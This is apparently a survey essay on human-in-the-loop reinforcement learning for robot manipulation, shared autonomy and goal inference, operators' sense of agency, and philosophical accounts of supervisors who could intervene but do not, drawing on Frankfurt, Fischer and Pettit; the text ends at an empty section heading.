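An example shows why long takeovers that keep ending in success inflate the value function. Suppose the policy moves the connector well for three steps, then tilts it at step 4 so that it catches on the edge of the port. The operator takes over from step 5, frees the connector and finishes the task at step 10, which earns a reward of 1. The discount is 0.95. A step's logged return is the discounted sum of the recorded rewards from that step onwards.

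| Step | Who acts | Logged return, reward for success | RLIF reward | Logged return, RLIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Policy, good action | 0.63 | 0 | −0.86 |
| 3 | Policy, good action | 0.70 | 0 | −0.95 |
| 4 | Policy, bad action | 0.74 | −1 | −1 |
| 5 | Operator | 0.77 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | Operator | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The bad action comes six steps before the reward, so its logged return is $0.95^6$, or about 0.74. That is higher than the return of any good action before it, because the bad action is closer to the end. RLIF gives the bad action −1, but the logged returns of the three good actions are then almost as low. The program cannot separate the good actions from the bad one using a single recording. It needs other attempts in which the same good start led to a better fourth step.

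HIL-SERL's critic can avoid crediting the bad action with the rescue because its target for step 4 is 0.95 times the value of what the policy itself would do at step 5, rather than the logged return. If the policy would leave the connector jammed, that value and the target are both 0. If the policy would free it in one attempt out of five and then finish as fast as the operator, the value is $0.2 \times 0.95^5$, and the target is about 0.15.

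But the recording shows only what happened after the operator's action at step 5, so the critic has to estimate the result of the policy's action from similar cases. If operators have rescued every jammed connector so far, all those cases ended in success and the estimate will probably be too high. More rescues of the same kind will not correct it. The critic needs data from attempts in which the policy acts from the jammed position and no operator intervenes afterwards. This is a good reason for operators to correct briefly and hand back control, as Luo, Xu and colleagues advise.

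The right value for step 4 also changes during training. Once the policy has learned to free a jammed connector, tilting the connector delays the task only a little, so the critic's value for that action should be higher than before.

### When people actually step in

The example assumes that the operator reacts immediately. *Q-OIL*, the study in which eight people supervised a simulated robot, suggests that operators often don't. The robot tended to make little progress in the steps before a takeover, but its last action before the takeover was about as good, relative to the best one available, as its actions at other times.

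This is awkward for RLIF. If the operator in the example waits until step 8, the −1 goes to step 7. The bad action at step 4 then has a logged return of −0.86, so it gets less blame than steps 5 to 7, even if those were sensible attempts to recover.

The researchers built a model that predicts a takeover when progress stalls and tested it on data they had held back. It identified 61 per cent of the moments when people were intervening, compared with 45 per cent for a model based on RLIF's assumption. But only 17.5 per cent of its predictions were correct, against 11 per cent for the other model, so most of what makes people intervene remains unexplained. The participants had also been trained on when to intervene, and the paper describes them as stepping in when they judged progress insufficient, so part of the pattern may come from their instructions.

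Only 52 to 70 per cent of each participant's corrections were better than the robot's own action, and about 30 per cent of takeovers left the robot further from finishing than before. Both results rely on a learned value function, which may score a workable grip too low if it is unfamiliar.

In a follow-up, four people supervised six learning methods on two simulated tasks. Neither RLIF nor HIL-SERL's method learned the tasks in the time allowed, which was 8,000 steps for one task and 12,000 for the other. HIL-SERL's USB run had 50,000 steps, so this is evidence about how fast the methods learn, not what they can eventually achieve.

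### Taking back credit for bad actions

Several methods from 2026 try to credit rescues more accurately. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, June 2026) presents PACT, which lowers the critic's targets for the robot's actions before a takeover.

PACT first finds the bad actions. A small network learns from 20 demonstrations to estimate how much of the task is complete, from 0 to 1. If the estimate drops by more than 0.045 within four steps, the program marks the start of a bad stretch. The stretch ends when progress resumes or the operator takes over.

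PACT then compares the critic's rating of the operator's action at the moment of takeover with its rating of the action the policy would have taken. It assumes that the operator's action is better. If the critic rates the policy's action at 0.70 and the operator's at 0.60, then on this assumption the critic is wrong by at least 0.10. PACT subtracts the full 0.10 from the target for the last step of the bad stretch and less for each earlier step, down to about 0.005 for the first. A separate training term moves the policy directly towards the operator's action and away from its own.

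Across five tasks on a real arm, average success rose from 58.0 per cent with HIL-SERL to 82.5 per cent with PACT, and the intervention rate during training fell from 47.1 to 32.3 per cent. On the insertion task, removing the correction to the critic cut success after 30 minutes from 90 to 60 per cent. Removing the direct push on the policy cut it only to 80 per cent, so the correction to the critic, which changes how credit is assigned, seems to matter more.

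It is less clear that PACT assigns the right amount of credit. Liu, Liu and colleagues compared the critics' estimates with logged returns on the bad stretches. HIL-SERL's estimates were too high by 0.02 to 0.11, and PACT's were too low by 0.04 to 0.15. On four of the five tasks, PACT was further from the logged return than HIL-SERL. But the logged return includes the operator's rescue, as the 0.74 in the example does, so a correct estimate of what the policy could do alone should be lower, by an amount nobody measured.

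PACT also makes no correction if the critic already prefers the operator's action, even when the step before the takeover has too much credit. It may also treat a useful detour as a bad stretch. HIL-SERL's USB policy learned to let go of a badly held connector and pick it up again, and a network trained on smooth demonstrations could score that as lost progress. Liu, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that tasks without steady progress may mislead it.

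### When the rescuer fumbles

An operator can also make mistakes at the start of a rescue. *ROVE* (2026), from XPENG Robotics, deals with this problem on a humanoid robot with dexterous hands. When the robot is about to fail, a supervisor pauses it, and a second person wearing a headset and motion-capture equipment tries to match the robot's pose before taking control. After taking over, even skilled operators tend to hesitate or pull the hand back while they adjust.

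As in RECAP, each step subtracts one point and a failed attempt ends with a large penalty, here 500 points. After a takeover, the program applies the same penalty when the operator stops adjusting and starts making steady progress. If the operator fumbles at steps 5 and 6 of the ten-step example, the penalty falls at step 6. Both the robot's mistake and the operator's fumbling then lead to a large loss, while the successful recovery from step 7 does not. RLIF would penalise step 4 and give the fumbling a reward of zero.

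ROVE's value function also favours the better outcomes in its data. An ordinary value function predicts the average result from a situation, which is low if many of the recorded attempts were clumsy. ROVE gives more weight to results that beat the prediction. At a setting of 0.8, for example, a result ten points better than predicted counts four times as much as one ten points worse. ROVE then labels actions as good or bad to train the policy, as RECAP does.

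Over three rounds of practice, success rose from 45.0 to 80.0 per cent on erasing a whiteboard and from 56.7 to 86.7 per cent on putting bread in a toaster. Each round added new data, so the placement of the penalty can explain only part of the gain. HG-DAgger, which was trained to copy the interventions, did worse on both tasks than the policy trained on demonstrations alone, and the robot often hesitated as the operators had.

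### Rewarding the rescue

*Q-OIL* also proposes a learning method that gives the operator's steps a small bonus so that the policy explores what the operator did. This could easily go wrong, because the policy may get a higher return by getting into trouble and waiting for help. With a bonus of 0.1 for each of steps 5 to 10, the logged return of the bad action at step 4 rises from 0.74 to about 1.24. If the policy had acted well at step 4 and finished at step 10 by itself, the return would have been only 0.74.

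The method avoids this by training two critics. One learns only from the task reward. The other adds the bonus for the current step but uses the first critic's estimate of later rewards. The operator's action at step 5 therefore gets the bonus, and the bad action at step 4 gets none of it. In simulation, success held steady when the researchers varied the bonus from 0.01 to 0.5. With a single critic, large bonuses made the policy worse.

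On a two-armed robot, Q-OIL slid a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack in 15 of 30 trials. A method that combined imitation with reinforcement learning but used no bonus never completed the whole task. On a pouring task, Q-OIL succeeded in seven trials and the other method in three, but each had only ten trials.

### Using corrections as limits

Another approach leaves the reward unchanged and adjusts how closely the policy must follow the operator. Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, noticed that people hanging up a decorative knot picked it up in much the same way each time, but their movements varied far more during the precise part of the task. Their method, SiLRI, keeps the policy close to human behaviour where people are consistent and gives reinforcement learning more freedom elsewhere. It reached 90 per cent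 success in at most half the time HIL-SERL needed.

Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *BEE*, apply the idea to each part of a movement separately. A large pretrained model proposes an action, and a second network predicts how a person would correct it and how much such corrections vary. The policy may depart from the predicted correction only within a limit on

$$\rho = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D} \frac{(a_i - \hat{a}_i)^2}{\sigma_i^2}$$

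where $a_i$ is one component of the policy's action, such as the movement of one joint, $\hat{a}_i$ is the predicted human correction, $\sigma_i$ is its typical variation, and $D$ is the number of components. When people corrected the arm that plugs in a phone charger, the least consistent joint varied about three times as much as the most consistent one. The same departure therefore counts about nine times as much on the consistent joint.

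BEE succeeded in an average of 91.2 per cent of trials across four tasks, compared with 38.8 per cent for the pretrained model and 57.5 per cent for RLT, a method that trains on the corrections directly. On the charger task, RLT's success rate fell to 58 per cent, below that of the model it started from. It reached 97 per cent with about three times as much practice, so BEE's advantage on that task is mostly that it learns faster.

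An operator can be consistently wrong, and one who always approaches the socket at a poor angle would impose a tight limit around that angle. BEE also relies on people to decide what counts as success, since on three of the four tasks the reward came from an operator pressing a button. Neither BEE nor SiLRI corrects the credit that a rescue gives to the mistake before it.

### Whose success the critic predicts

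The logged return of 0.74 overestimates what the policy would achieve alone. It is exactly right for the coupled system of policy, robot and operator, if the operator always steps in at once and always succeeds.

The choice of prediction is built into the learning rule and cannot be settled from the recording of the ten steps. A critic trained on logged returns credits the policy's actions with whatever the operator achieves afterwards. HIL-SERL's target assumes the policy controls every future step, so it leaves the operator out. RLIF treats the operator as part of the surroundings, rather like an obstacle the robot should learn not to hit.

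A robot that will work alone needs a critic that predicts what the policy can do alone. For a robot with an operator on call, it may be more useful to predict what the robot and operator can do together, but training a policy on that prediction does little to discourage reliance on the operator. The robot's designers could subtract a penalty for each takeover from the reward for success, though they would have to decide how much the operator's time is worth. With a penalty of 0.5, the bad action at step 4 would have a logged return of 0.24, and with a penalty of 1 it would be −0.26.

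## Shared autonomy: one movement from two sources

The table of the ten-step rescue names either the policy or the operator as the one acting in each row. In shared autonomy, no step could be assigned to just one of them, because the person's command and the machine's command jointly determine each movement. A recording can still show both commands and the resulting motion.

### Blending two commands

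The simplest way to combine the commands is a weighted average, which roboticists call policy blending. Jonnavittula and Losey (2021), in *Learning to Share Autonomy Across Repeated Interaction*, write it as

$$a = \beta\, a_R + (1-\beta)\, a_H$$

where $a_R$ is the machine's command, $a_H$ is the person's, and $\beta$, between 0 and 1, is the machine's share. Suppose the policy commands 6 centimetres per second towards the USB port, the operator pushes the 3D mouse the same way for 2 centimetres per second, and $\beta$ is 0.75. The arm moves at $0.75 \times 6 + 0.25 \times 2 = 5$ centimetres per second, a speed that neither commanded.

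The operator's command has a quarter of the weight here but supplies only a tenth of the speed. To stop the arm, the operator would have to command 18 centimetres per second backwards, three times the policy's forward speed. In some systems, though, $\beta$ drops as soon as the two commands disagree, so a gentle pull may be enough. The operator's control therefore depends both on the current value of $\beta$ and on how $\beta$ responds to their commands.

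Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, object that blending combines two decisions without evaluating the movement that results. If a capacitor stands in front of the port, the operator may steer round it to the left while the policy steers round it to the right. Either route would work, but the average runs straight into the capacitor. (A blended path can also suggest a goal that neither party has.)

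Alternatively, the machine can choose its action after receiving the person's command, which Yousefi and colleagues call policy shaping. The person's command is an input to the machine's calculation, and only the machine's output goes to the motors, whereas in blending both commands reach the robot in parallel. Policy shaping has no $\beta$ to indicate the operator's influence, which is instead measured by how much the machine's output changes when the operator's input does.

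### Working out what the person wants

To help, a machine needs some estimate of what the person is trying to do. Many systems hold a list of possible goals with a probability for each, and update the probabilities after every joystick input using Bayes' rule:

$$p(g \mid u) = \frac{p(u \mid g)\, p(g)}{\sum_{g'} p(u \mid g')\, p(g')}$$

Here $g$ is a goal, $u$ is the input, and the likelihood $p(u \mid g)$ is how probable that input would be from someone who wanted $g$.

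Suppose a motherboard has two ports side by side, and each starts with a 0.5 probability of being the one the operator wants. The operator pushes left, which has a likelihood of 0.8 if they want the left port and 0.2 if they want the right. The probability of the left port becomes $0.8 \times 0.5 / (0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.5) = 0.80$. A second push to the left raises it to $0.8 \times 0.8 / (0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2)$, or about 0.94.

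The likelihoods come from a model of how people steer. In Javdani and colleagues' version, an input becomes exponentially less probable the more it adds to the cost of reaching the goal. Their update uses only the person's inputs. If the program also counted the robot's motion as evidence, then once it rated the left port slightly more probable, it would move the arm left, that movement would raise the port's probability, and the estimate would keep climbing with no further input from the person.

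Even with this precaution, the probabilities can become too extreme. Aronson and Short (2024), in *Control-Theoretic Analysis of Shared Control Systems*, point out that the evidence for a goal accumulates without limit. In the example, each push to the left multiplies the odds by four. After ten pushes the odds are about a million to one, and an operator who changes their mind needs ten pushes to the right to get back to even. Javdani and colleagues' model ignores this case because it assumes that people never change their goal. Aronson and Short suggest making old evidence fade. If the logarithm of the odds halves before each update, the probability never passes 0.94, and one push to the right restores even odds. They have not tried the change with users.

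A goal missing from the list causes a different failure. If the operator is heading for a third port that the program doesn't know about, their input might have a likelihood of 0.04 under the left port and 0.01 under the right. Bayes' rule compares the listed goals only with one another, so the left port still gets a probability of 0.80. In *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy*, Zurek, Bobu and colleagues (2021) therefore measure separately how well the best listed goal explains the person's path. If the fit is poor, the person gets full control and can demonstrate the new task, which the program adds to its list. When they simulated an arm moving towards an unlisted goal, the probability of a wrong goal quickly rose to 1. A rule based on that probability would have taken all control from the person, but their measure left the person in charge.

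### Helping before the goal is clear

A blending system typically waits until one goal is probable enough and only then assists. Javdani and colleagues argue that this wastes the period when help may be most useful, since some movements suit every goal on the list. If both ports lie ahead, moving forward is right whichever one the operator wants. Their method picks the action with the lowest expected cost over all the goals:

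$$a^* = \arg\min_a \sum_g p(g)\, Q_g(x, u, a)$$

where $Q_g$ is the cost still to come if the goal is $g$, given the robot's position $x$ and the operator's input $u$. (Here $Q$ counts costs, whereas in the earlier sections it counted rewards.) The calculation pretends that the goal will become known at the next step, which makes it fast enough to run 50 times a second. It also means that the robot never moves merely to find out what the person wants. In their experiments the arm carried out the operator's command and the assistance together.

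They tested the method on 23 people and excluded one. Each person used a joystick to position a fork above one of three bites of food. The joystick moved the arm in only two directions at a time, so people had to keep switching modes. Blending helped only 31 per cent of the time, because its confidence in the predicted goal took 29.4 seconds on average to get high enough. By then people had done the hardest part, turning the fork to point down. With the new method they speared the right bite more often and finished faster than with blending or unassisted driving.

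The new method's average success was also slightly higher than full autonomy's, though the difference could be chance. Javdani and colleagues attribute the difference to people nudging the fork to correct small errors in the camera's estimate of where the food was. As they did this, the assistance kept pushing the fork back to the wrong spot.

### Learned assistance

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network without giving it a list of goals. The network receives the person's command along with the sensor readings and learns by reinforcement learning what each possible action is worth. The machine then executes the action closest to the person's command among those that are good enough, as defined by a tolerance setting. At 0.6, an action qualifies if it is worth at least 40 per cent as much as the best one, with the worst counted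 as zero. At 0 the machine always takes the best action, and at 1 it always executes the person's command.

The main test was a video game in which a spacecraft has to land between two flags that only the human pilot can see. A simulated pilot with slow reactions landed correctly in 15 per cent of attempts and the learned "copilot" alone in 2.6 per cent, but together they managed 28.7 per cent. Twelve people then played, and all of them landed more often and crashed less with the copilot. Four more people flew a real quadrotor. In those flights the tolerance was 1 whenever the person pressed a key and 0 otherwise, which by the rule above gives each side full control in turn. The flights are good evidence for dividing a task between person and machine, but the two never shared control of a movement.

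Later systems required even less information about the person's aim. *Residual Policy Learning for Shared Autonomy* (2020) trained one copilot without information about the specific task and used it for every pilot. *AvE* (2020) rewarded the machine for keeping the spacecraft easy to control, whatever the person meant to do with it.

Jonnavittula and Losey's robot learns from one person's habits. The first few times someone opens their fridge with a wheelchair-mounted arm, they control the whole movement by joystick. A network then learns to recognise the beginning of the task and reproduce the person's earlier commands. $\beta$ rises when the current inputs resemble earlier ones and falls towards 0 when they don't. Even when $\beta$ is high, the person still shapes the movement, because the machine's command imitates the ones they gave before.

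### Systems since 2025

Recent systems often start from a large pretrained policy that can already attempt many tasks. *SAPS* combines a person's gamepad commands with the output of such a model, and compares three ways of setting the machine's share whenever the person is steering. One fixes it at a half. Another sets it to zero, which is a takeover. The third makes it depend on the angle $\theta$ between the two commands:

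$$\beta = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-6\cos\theta}}$$

If the commands point the same way, $\beta$ is about 0.998 and the machine's command goes through almost unchanged. $\beta$ is 0.5 if the commands are at right angles and about 0.002 if they are opposed. When the person lets go, the policy has full control under all three rules.

Fourteen people tried each method on two simulated tasks, and thirteen of them also tried each method on two real ones, stacking cups and taking a pen out of a cup.

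| Method | Success, simulation | Success, real arm | Time with human input, real arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 8.3% | 8.3% | 0% |
| Person alone | 44.0% | 34.5% | 100% |
| Equal blend | 44.0% | 64.3% | 45.4% |
| Blend weighted by agreement | 75.0% | 67.2% | 43.0% |
| Takeover | 65.5% | 77.4% | 44.3% |

On the real arm, every combination did far better than the person or the policy alone, on tasks where the policy nearly always failed without help. The equal blend did not help in simulation, probably because one task needed a long movement against the policy's direction, and equal and opposite commands cancel out. Takeovers had the highest success rate and the most first-place votes on the real arm, so the study provides no evidence that sharing each movement beats taking turns. Even in the equal blend, people touched the controls less than half the time, so the policy alone controlled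 most steps of a "shared" attempt.

*Assistron* (2026) uses the person's commands earlier, to steer a pretrained model as it generates its action, and the model needs no retraining. An engineer can write the two commands side by side with SAPS, but finding out what Assistron's model would have done alone requires running it again without the person's input.

Work on goal inference has also continued. *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks* (2026) uses the operator's gaze as well as the arm's motion, and sets the level of autonomy by the entropy of the goal probabilities, which measures how uncertain the goal is. In the two-port example, the entropy is 1 bit at the start, 0.72 after one push and 0.32 after two. The robot gradually does more as the entropy falls. Operators normally cannot see these probabilities, so *What Is My Robot Thinking?*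 (2026) displays a box round the object that the robot has inferred as the target, or boxes round all the candidates with a confidence score on each.

The term "shared autonomy" now also covers handovers. In *I See What You Want* (2026), a model uses video of a person teleoperating the robot to describe their task in words, then passes the description to a policy that finishes the task. After the handover, the person's intention still guides everything the policy does, but they no longer control the robot's motion.

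### Each side adapts to the other

Several experiments show that people steer differently when they have help, although goal inference usually assumes that they don't. Javdani and colleagues had ten people pick up objects with their method and with blending. One participant relied mostly on the assistance and added only enough input to pick out the right object. This person never moved the joystick in one of the three directions because the robot always went that way by itself. Others repeatedly pushed against the assistance. Reddy and colleagues' quadrotor pilots gave steady input when flying alone, but with the copilot they turned the drone to aim its camera and then let the copilot handle the landing.

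In *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy*, Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues (2017) built a robot that exploits this flexibility. They had 51 people use a joystick to clear two bottles off a table. Each person chose which bottle to take first, and the experimenters then made the other one the better choice for the robot. The robot's program scored 11 points for the better bottle and 10 for the person's. It lost up to 0.32 points for each step in which the robot and the person seemed to be heading for different bottles, so about three steps of open disagreement cancelled the gain. The program estimated from the person's reactions how likely they were to switch, and the robot kept heading for the better bottle if they seemed willing but went to theirs if they insisted.

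By the last of three trials, 9 of the 16 people with this robot were steering towards the bottle they had not originally chosen, and 12 had done so at least once. Only 2 of 17 changed bottles when the robot followed their preference. Trust in the first robot averaged 3.94 out of 5, which was higher than trust in a robot that always went for its own bottle and not significantly different from trust in the one that followed people's preference. People may have yielded easily, since little depended on which bottle went first and the experimenters had warned them that the robot "has a mind of its own". Still, all but one of those who switched gave reasons connected with the robot's behaviour, and the preference they expressed with the joystick was one the robot had helped to create.

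Adaptation can also change what a command means. Aronson and Short analyse a simple version of Javdani and colleagues' method, in which only the machine's output reaches the robot and there are no obstacles. The arm always heads for the average of the goal positions, weighted by their probabilities. If two ports are 2 centimetres apart, a probability of 0.80 for the left port puts this point 4 millimetres from that port, and a probability of 0.94 puts it about 1.2 millimetres away. The joystick moves this invisible point, and the arm follows it. Aronson and Short compare this to controlling a car's speed only through cruise control.

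An operator who wants to stop halfway between the ports has to push left and right in turn to keep the probabilities even. The program treats each push as evidence that the operator wants one of the ports, although they want neither. No joystick movement will lift the connector away from the board, because no goal on the list lies in that direction.

The machine's policy is just as hard to judge without its partner. Reddy and colleagues trained copilots with different simulated pilots, then swapped the pairings. One pilot only pushed sideways towards the landing site and never fired the main engine. It landed in 46 per cent of attempts with the copilot trained alongside it, in 10 per cent with a copilot trained for a pilot that pressed wrong keys, and never with one trained for a pilot with slow reactions. Testing the first copilot alone would reveal little about how it behaves with a pilot,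 just as testing an operator alone would reveal little if that operator had learned to leave half the work to the machine.

### The feeling of being the one who acts

Psychologists use the term "sense of agency" for the feeling that one's own actions are changing things in the world. *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (Collier, Narayan and Admoni, 2025) measured it in 24 people who steered a robot arm to objects with a joystick. Each person made grasps with the robot's share of control set at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, in random order and without knowing the setting. After each one, they rated four statements, such as "I felt as if I was causing the movement I saw", on a five-point scale.

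As the robot's share rose, agreement fell on all four and the arm's path got shorter. Across the 120 grasps, a stronger sense of agency went with a longer path (a correlation of 0.52). The robot's share affects both, so the correlation doesn't show that feeling in control makes people steer badly. The blend applied only to direction. The joystick set the speed, and the arm stood still unless the person pushed the joystick. Even at a share of 1, people still decided when the arm moved and how fast, but most of them did not feel that the movement was theirs.

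When Collier and colleagues let the same people set the share of control themselves with a dial, the average setting was at or near 0.5 in 53.6 per cent of trials. This is weak evidence of what they prefer, because the dial started every trial at 0.5 and that may have drawn them towards that value. In two thirds of trials, they did not change the setting after the trial began.

Javdani and colleagues found the same decline. In the feeding study, people felt most in control when driving unassisted, followed by blending, the new method and full autonomy, and every difference was statistically significant. The ten people who picked up objects also felt less in control with the new method than with blending, but their ratings of whether the robot "did what I wanted" differed less. People can apparently feel less in control of a robot even when it does what they want.

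More assistance does not always weaken the feeling of control. Collier and colleagues cite several experiments in which automation strengthened it, including one by Inoue, Takeda and Kimura in which people took credit for an improvement they knew the assistance had produced. In *Affective Shared Autonomy*, Liang, Tian and colleagues (2026) had 30 people work with two robot arms. Ten had no help, ten had help triggered by the geometry of the task, and ten had help triggered by signs of stress or frustration. Their average ratings of overall control were 5.8, 6.5 and 7.4 out of 10, respectively. The groups were small, Liang and colleagues ran no significance tests on the ratings, and the program identified the operator's emotional state correctly only 26 per cent of the time. The help also took over one pair of arms at a time, which may disturb the feeling less than a constant pull on every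 movement.

A leading explanation, the comparator model, fits both kinds of result. In this model, people compare the outcome they expected from an action with the one they observe, and feel less agency when the two differ noticeably. Collier and colleagues propose tracking this difference with the angle between the person's command and the arm's actual movement. In the blending example at the start of this section, both commands pointed at the port, so the angle is zero and the operator should feel in control. If the policy instead pushes right at 6 centimetres per second while the operator pushes forward at 2, the arm moves right at 4.5 and forward at 0.5. This movement is about 84 degrees away from the operator's command, so the operator should feel much less in control, even though they contribute the same 0.5 centimetres per second in both cases.

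The ratings are therefore good evidence of what using the arm is like, which matters because people may abandon a device that makes them feel powerless. But they don't reliably show who acted, because a policy that happens to agree with the operator can make nearly all of a movement without the operator noticing. Only the operator gives ratings, so they also can't show whether the operator and robot form a joint agent or the robot extends the operator's own agency.

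People misattribute actions even when they alone control the robot. In the feeding study, 19 participants missed the food at least once while driving the arm without assistance. Only two commented on their own performance. Others complained that the system "seemed off for some reason", or blamed the joystick or their view of the plate.

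## Supervisors who could take over but do not

The frozen USB policy made its 100 test insertions without human intervention. Suppose a supervisor had watched them all with one hand on the 3D mouse but never used it. The recorded movements would have been the same without the supervisor. If this person had a share in the insertions, it must come from what they would have done if something had gone wrong.

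### The coasting driver and the man who waits

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued in *The Problem of Action* (1978) that being ready to intervene can be enough to count as guiding a movement. In his central example, which Di Nucci quotes in *Frankfurt vs. Frankfurt*, a car coasts downhill by gravity alone, and the driver likes its speed and direction and never touches the controls. Frankfurt holds that the driver is still guiding the car, because the driver "was prepared to intervene if necessary" and could have done so "more or less effectively".

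The example rests on Frankfurt's definition of purposive behaviour, which requires that something stands ready to make up for interference and that the adjustments have a different explanation from the interference itself. A driver who steers back after a gust meets both conditions, while a gust that pushes the car off line, bounces off a wall and pushes it back meets only the first. Purposive behaviour is an action only if the agent guides it. In Carter's summary of the article, a pupil that widens as the light fades is moving purposively, but the person isn't guiding it.

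Frankfurt was arguing against what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* calls the standard theory, in which a movement is an intentional action if the agent's desires, beliefs and intentions cause it in the right way. On that theory, it is harder to credit a supervisor who never intervenes with part of the action, because their wish to see the cable plugged in doesn't cause any of the arm's movements. They may have started the run, but someone who left right afterwards could have done that too.

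Nine years earlier, Frankfurt (1969), in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, had described another person who stands ready to intervene but does nothing. Black wants Jones to perform a certain action but would rather not reveal this. He waits until Jones is about to decide. If Jones were going to decide against the action, Black would make him do it through a threat, a potion, hypnosis or direct interference with his brain. But Jones decides on the action for his own reasons, and Black never intervenes. Frankfurt concludes that Jones is just as responsible as he would have been without Black, even though he couldn't have avoided the action. He uses the case to argue against the principle that people are responsible only for what they could have avoided doing.

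Frankfurt argues that a circumstance can make an action unavoidable and still play no part in bringing it about. With Black in the background, "everything happened just as it would have happened without Black's presence". The USB insertions also happened just as they would have without the supervisor beside the arm. If the supervisor is like the driver, they still guided the arm, but if they are like Black, they played no part in the insertions.

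### What separates the two cases

Black and the driver are both watching, able to act and content with what they see. Part of the disagreement disappears once we separate two questions. The coasting example is about whether a movement counts as someone's action, whereas the Black example is about how much responsibility Jones bears. Jones could be just as responsible even if Black also took part. Di Nucci concludes in a footnote that if the capacity to correct is enough for guidance, Black takes part even when he does nothing.

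Di Nucci finds a sharper conflict in the case where Black does interfere. With Black controlling his brain, Jones would guide nothing, so by the 1978 account the action would be Black's. But the 1969 argument works only if Jones performs the action whatever happens. A defender might reply that Black could grab the wheel long enough to take the right exit and then let Jones drive on. Di Nucci answers that Jones was heading elsewhere and would turn back, so Black would have to keep interfering until he was effectively driving. This answer applies less well to robots. When a policy jams the connector and an operator frees it, the policy will often continue towards the port, so the operator can take over briefly and leave the rest of the movement to the policy.

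A more useful difference is whether anything else is doing the correcting. Gravity doesn't steer, so without the driver the car leaves the road at the next bend. Jones, by contrast, manages his own conduct and would carry on unchanged if Black went home. A case from Fischer (1997), in *Responsibility, Control, and Omissions*, falls in between. A learner turns right in a car with dual controls, and the instructor would have forced the car right if the learner had tried to go anywhere else. Fischer says the learner has guidance control, because the learner actually steers, but lacks regulative control, which is the power to steer differently. (Fischer uses "guidance" more narrowly than Frankfurt did in 1978, when it included readiness that nobody used.)

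The USB policy is more like the learner than like gravity, because it repositions the connector when the connector drifts. But it can correct only the kinds of trouble that its training covered. If the cable snags on a screw in a way the policy can't handle, only the supervisor would respond. So the supervisor is in Black's position for faults that the policy would correct itself, and in the driver's position for faults that it wouldn't. As the policy gets better at recovering, the supervisor's readiness to step in guides less of what the arm does, even if they watch just as closely.

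The guidance account may still include too many people. A technician at the next bench who would press the emergency stop if the arm hit someone is also watching, able to intervene and content to let the arm continue. Yet the technician doesn't seem to be helping to plug in cables. One could restrict guidance to people who have taken on the job of keeping the arm on course, but then guidance would depend partly on a person's role, whereas Frankfurt made it depend only on readiness to intervene.

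### Being in a position to act

Frankfurt's driver has to be willing to intervene and able to do it in time. An attentive supervisor with a hand on the mouse meets both conditions for slow failures such as a jammed connector. But if they need a second to react, the policy sends ten more commands before they can intervene, so they can't guide the arm through a failure that lasts half a second.

A supervisor at the controls may still fail to rescue the robot. Popular Science's *New study* describes a 2016 Stanford University experiment in which 22 drivers took over from a self-driving car, drove down a straight and changed lanes. While the drivers' hands were off the wheel, the researchers changed the steering response to imitate a car at higher speed. According to the article, people may falter in such handovers. A supervisor who last drove the arm an hour ago, with a different object in the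 gripper, could have the same trouble.

A distracted supervisor is willing to help but often can't, because they don't see the problem. On the guidance account, they share in the arm's movement only while they are looking up from their phone, even though the arm moves the same way throughout. Likewise, a driver who falls asleep while coasting downhill has stopped driving, even if the car stays on the same path.

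Suppose one person watches ten robots, looking at each for two seconds in turn. Each robot then goes unseen for 18 seconds at a time. A USB attempt lasts at most 12 seconds, so an entire attempt can happen between glances, without the supervisor seeing or guiding it. An alarm would help, but only with faults it detects, and a policy that is confidently wrong may not set it off.

A supervisor may also be responsible for doing nothing, whether or not they share in the robot's action. On Fischer's account, a person controls an omission if their staying still comes from a process in them that responds to reasons and a different movement would have changed the outcome. In his example, John sees a child struggling in the sea and can't be bothered to help. Unknown to John, sharks would have eaten him before he reached the child. Fischer holds him responsible for not trying, but not for failing to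 save the child. Likewise, a supervisor who lets the arm crush a connector, unaware that the mouse is unplugged, is responsible for not trying to stop the arm, but not for failing to save the connector.

The distracted supervisor is closer to Sam, in an example Fischer takes from Randolph Clarke. Sam promises to babysit, forgets, and doesn't turn up. If he had been about to remember, a scientist would have stopped him, but this was never necessary. Clarke thinks Sam is responsible for not turning up because he is responsible for forgetting, and his absence depended on that. The person supervising ten robots has a better excuse than Sam. They could have saved the seventh robot only by looking away from the third, so more of the blame belongs to whoever decided that one person was enough.

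An attentive supervisor therefore controls their decision to leave the arm alone, in both good and bad runs. That makes them answerable for letting the arm continue, but it doesn't by itself mean they performed the insertion.

### Virtual control

The philosopher Philip Pettit calls this standby influence virtual control. He developed the idea to explain how self-interest can matter to people who rarely think about it. Most people keep their promises out of habit or because they accept a rule, but they might start weighing their own interests if keeping promises became ruinous. *Rules, Equilibria and Virtual Control* (Hindriks, 2021) summarises the theory as saying that rules explain why a social regularity persists, while self-interest explains why it is resilient.

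In the arm's case, connectors keep going into ports because of the policy, and they would still go in after a fault because the supervisor would step in. The supervisor's contribution can be measured. If the policy alone fails in five attempts out of 100 and the supervisor would rescue four of them, their virtual control adds four successful insertions per 100 attempts.

The Black example suggests the objection that "control" seems too strong a word for a supervisor who had no effect. If everything happened as it would have without the supervisor, an explanation of what happened can leave them out. A fire extinguisher on the wall makes a kitchen safer, but nobody would mention it to explain how the cook made dinner.

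Pettit's defender can answer that resilience is a property of a long series of attempts, not of any single one. In a thousand insertions some faults will occur and the supervisor will act, so the day's output will depend on the supervisor. This works for the series, but it gives the supervisor no share in an insertion that went well without them. *The Virtual Reality of the Invisible Hand* raises a related doubt about Pettit's original use of the idea. It finds virtual self-interest helpful for interpreting economists' explanations, but doubts that it reconciles the self-interested mind of economics with the mind as people ordinarily understand it.

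### When a program takes silence for approval

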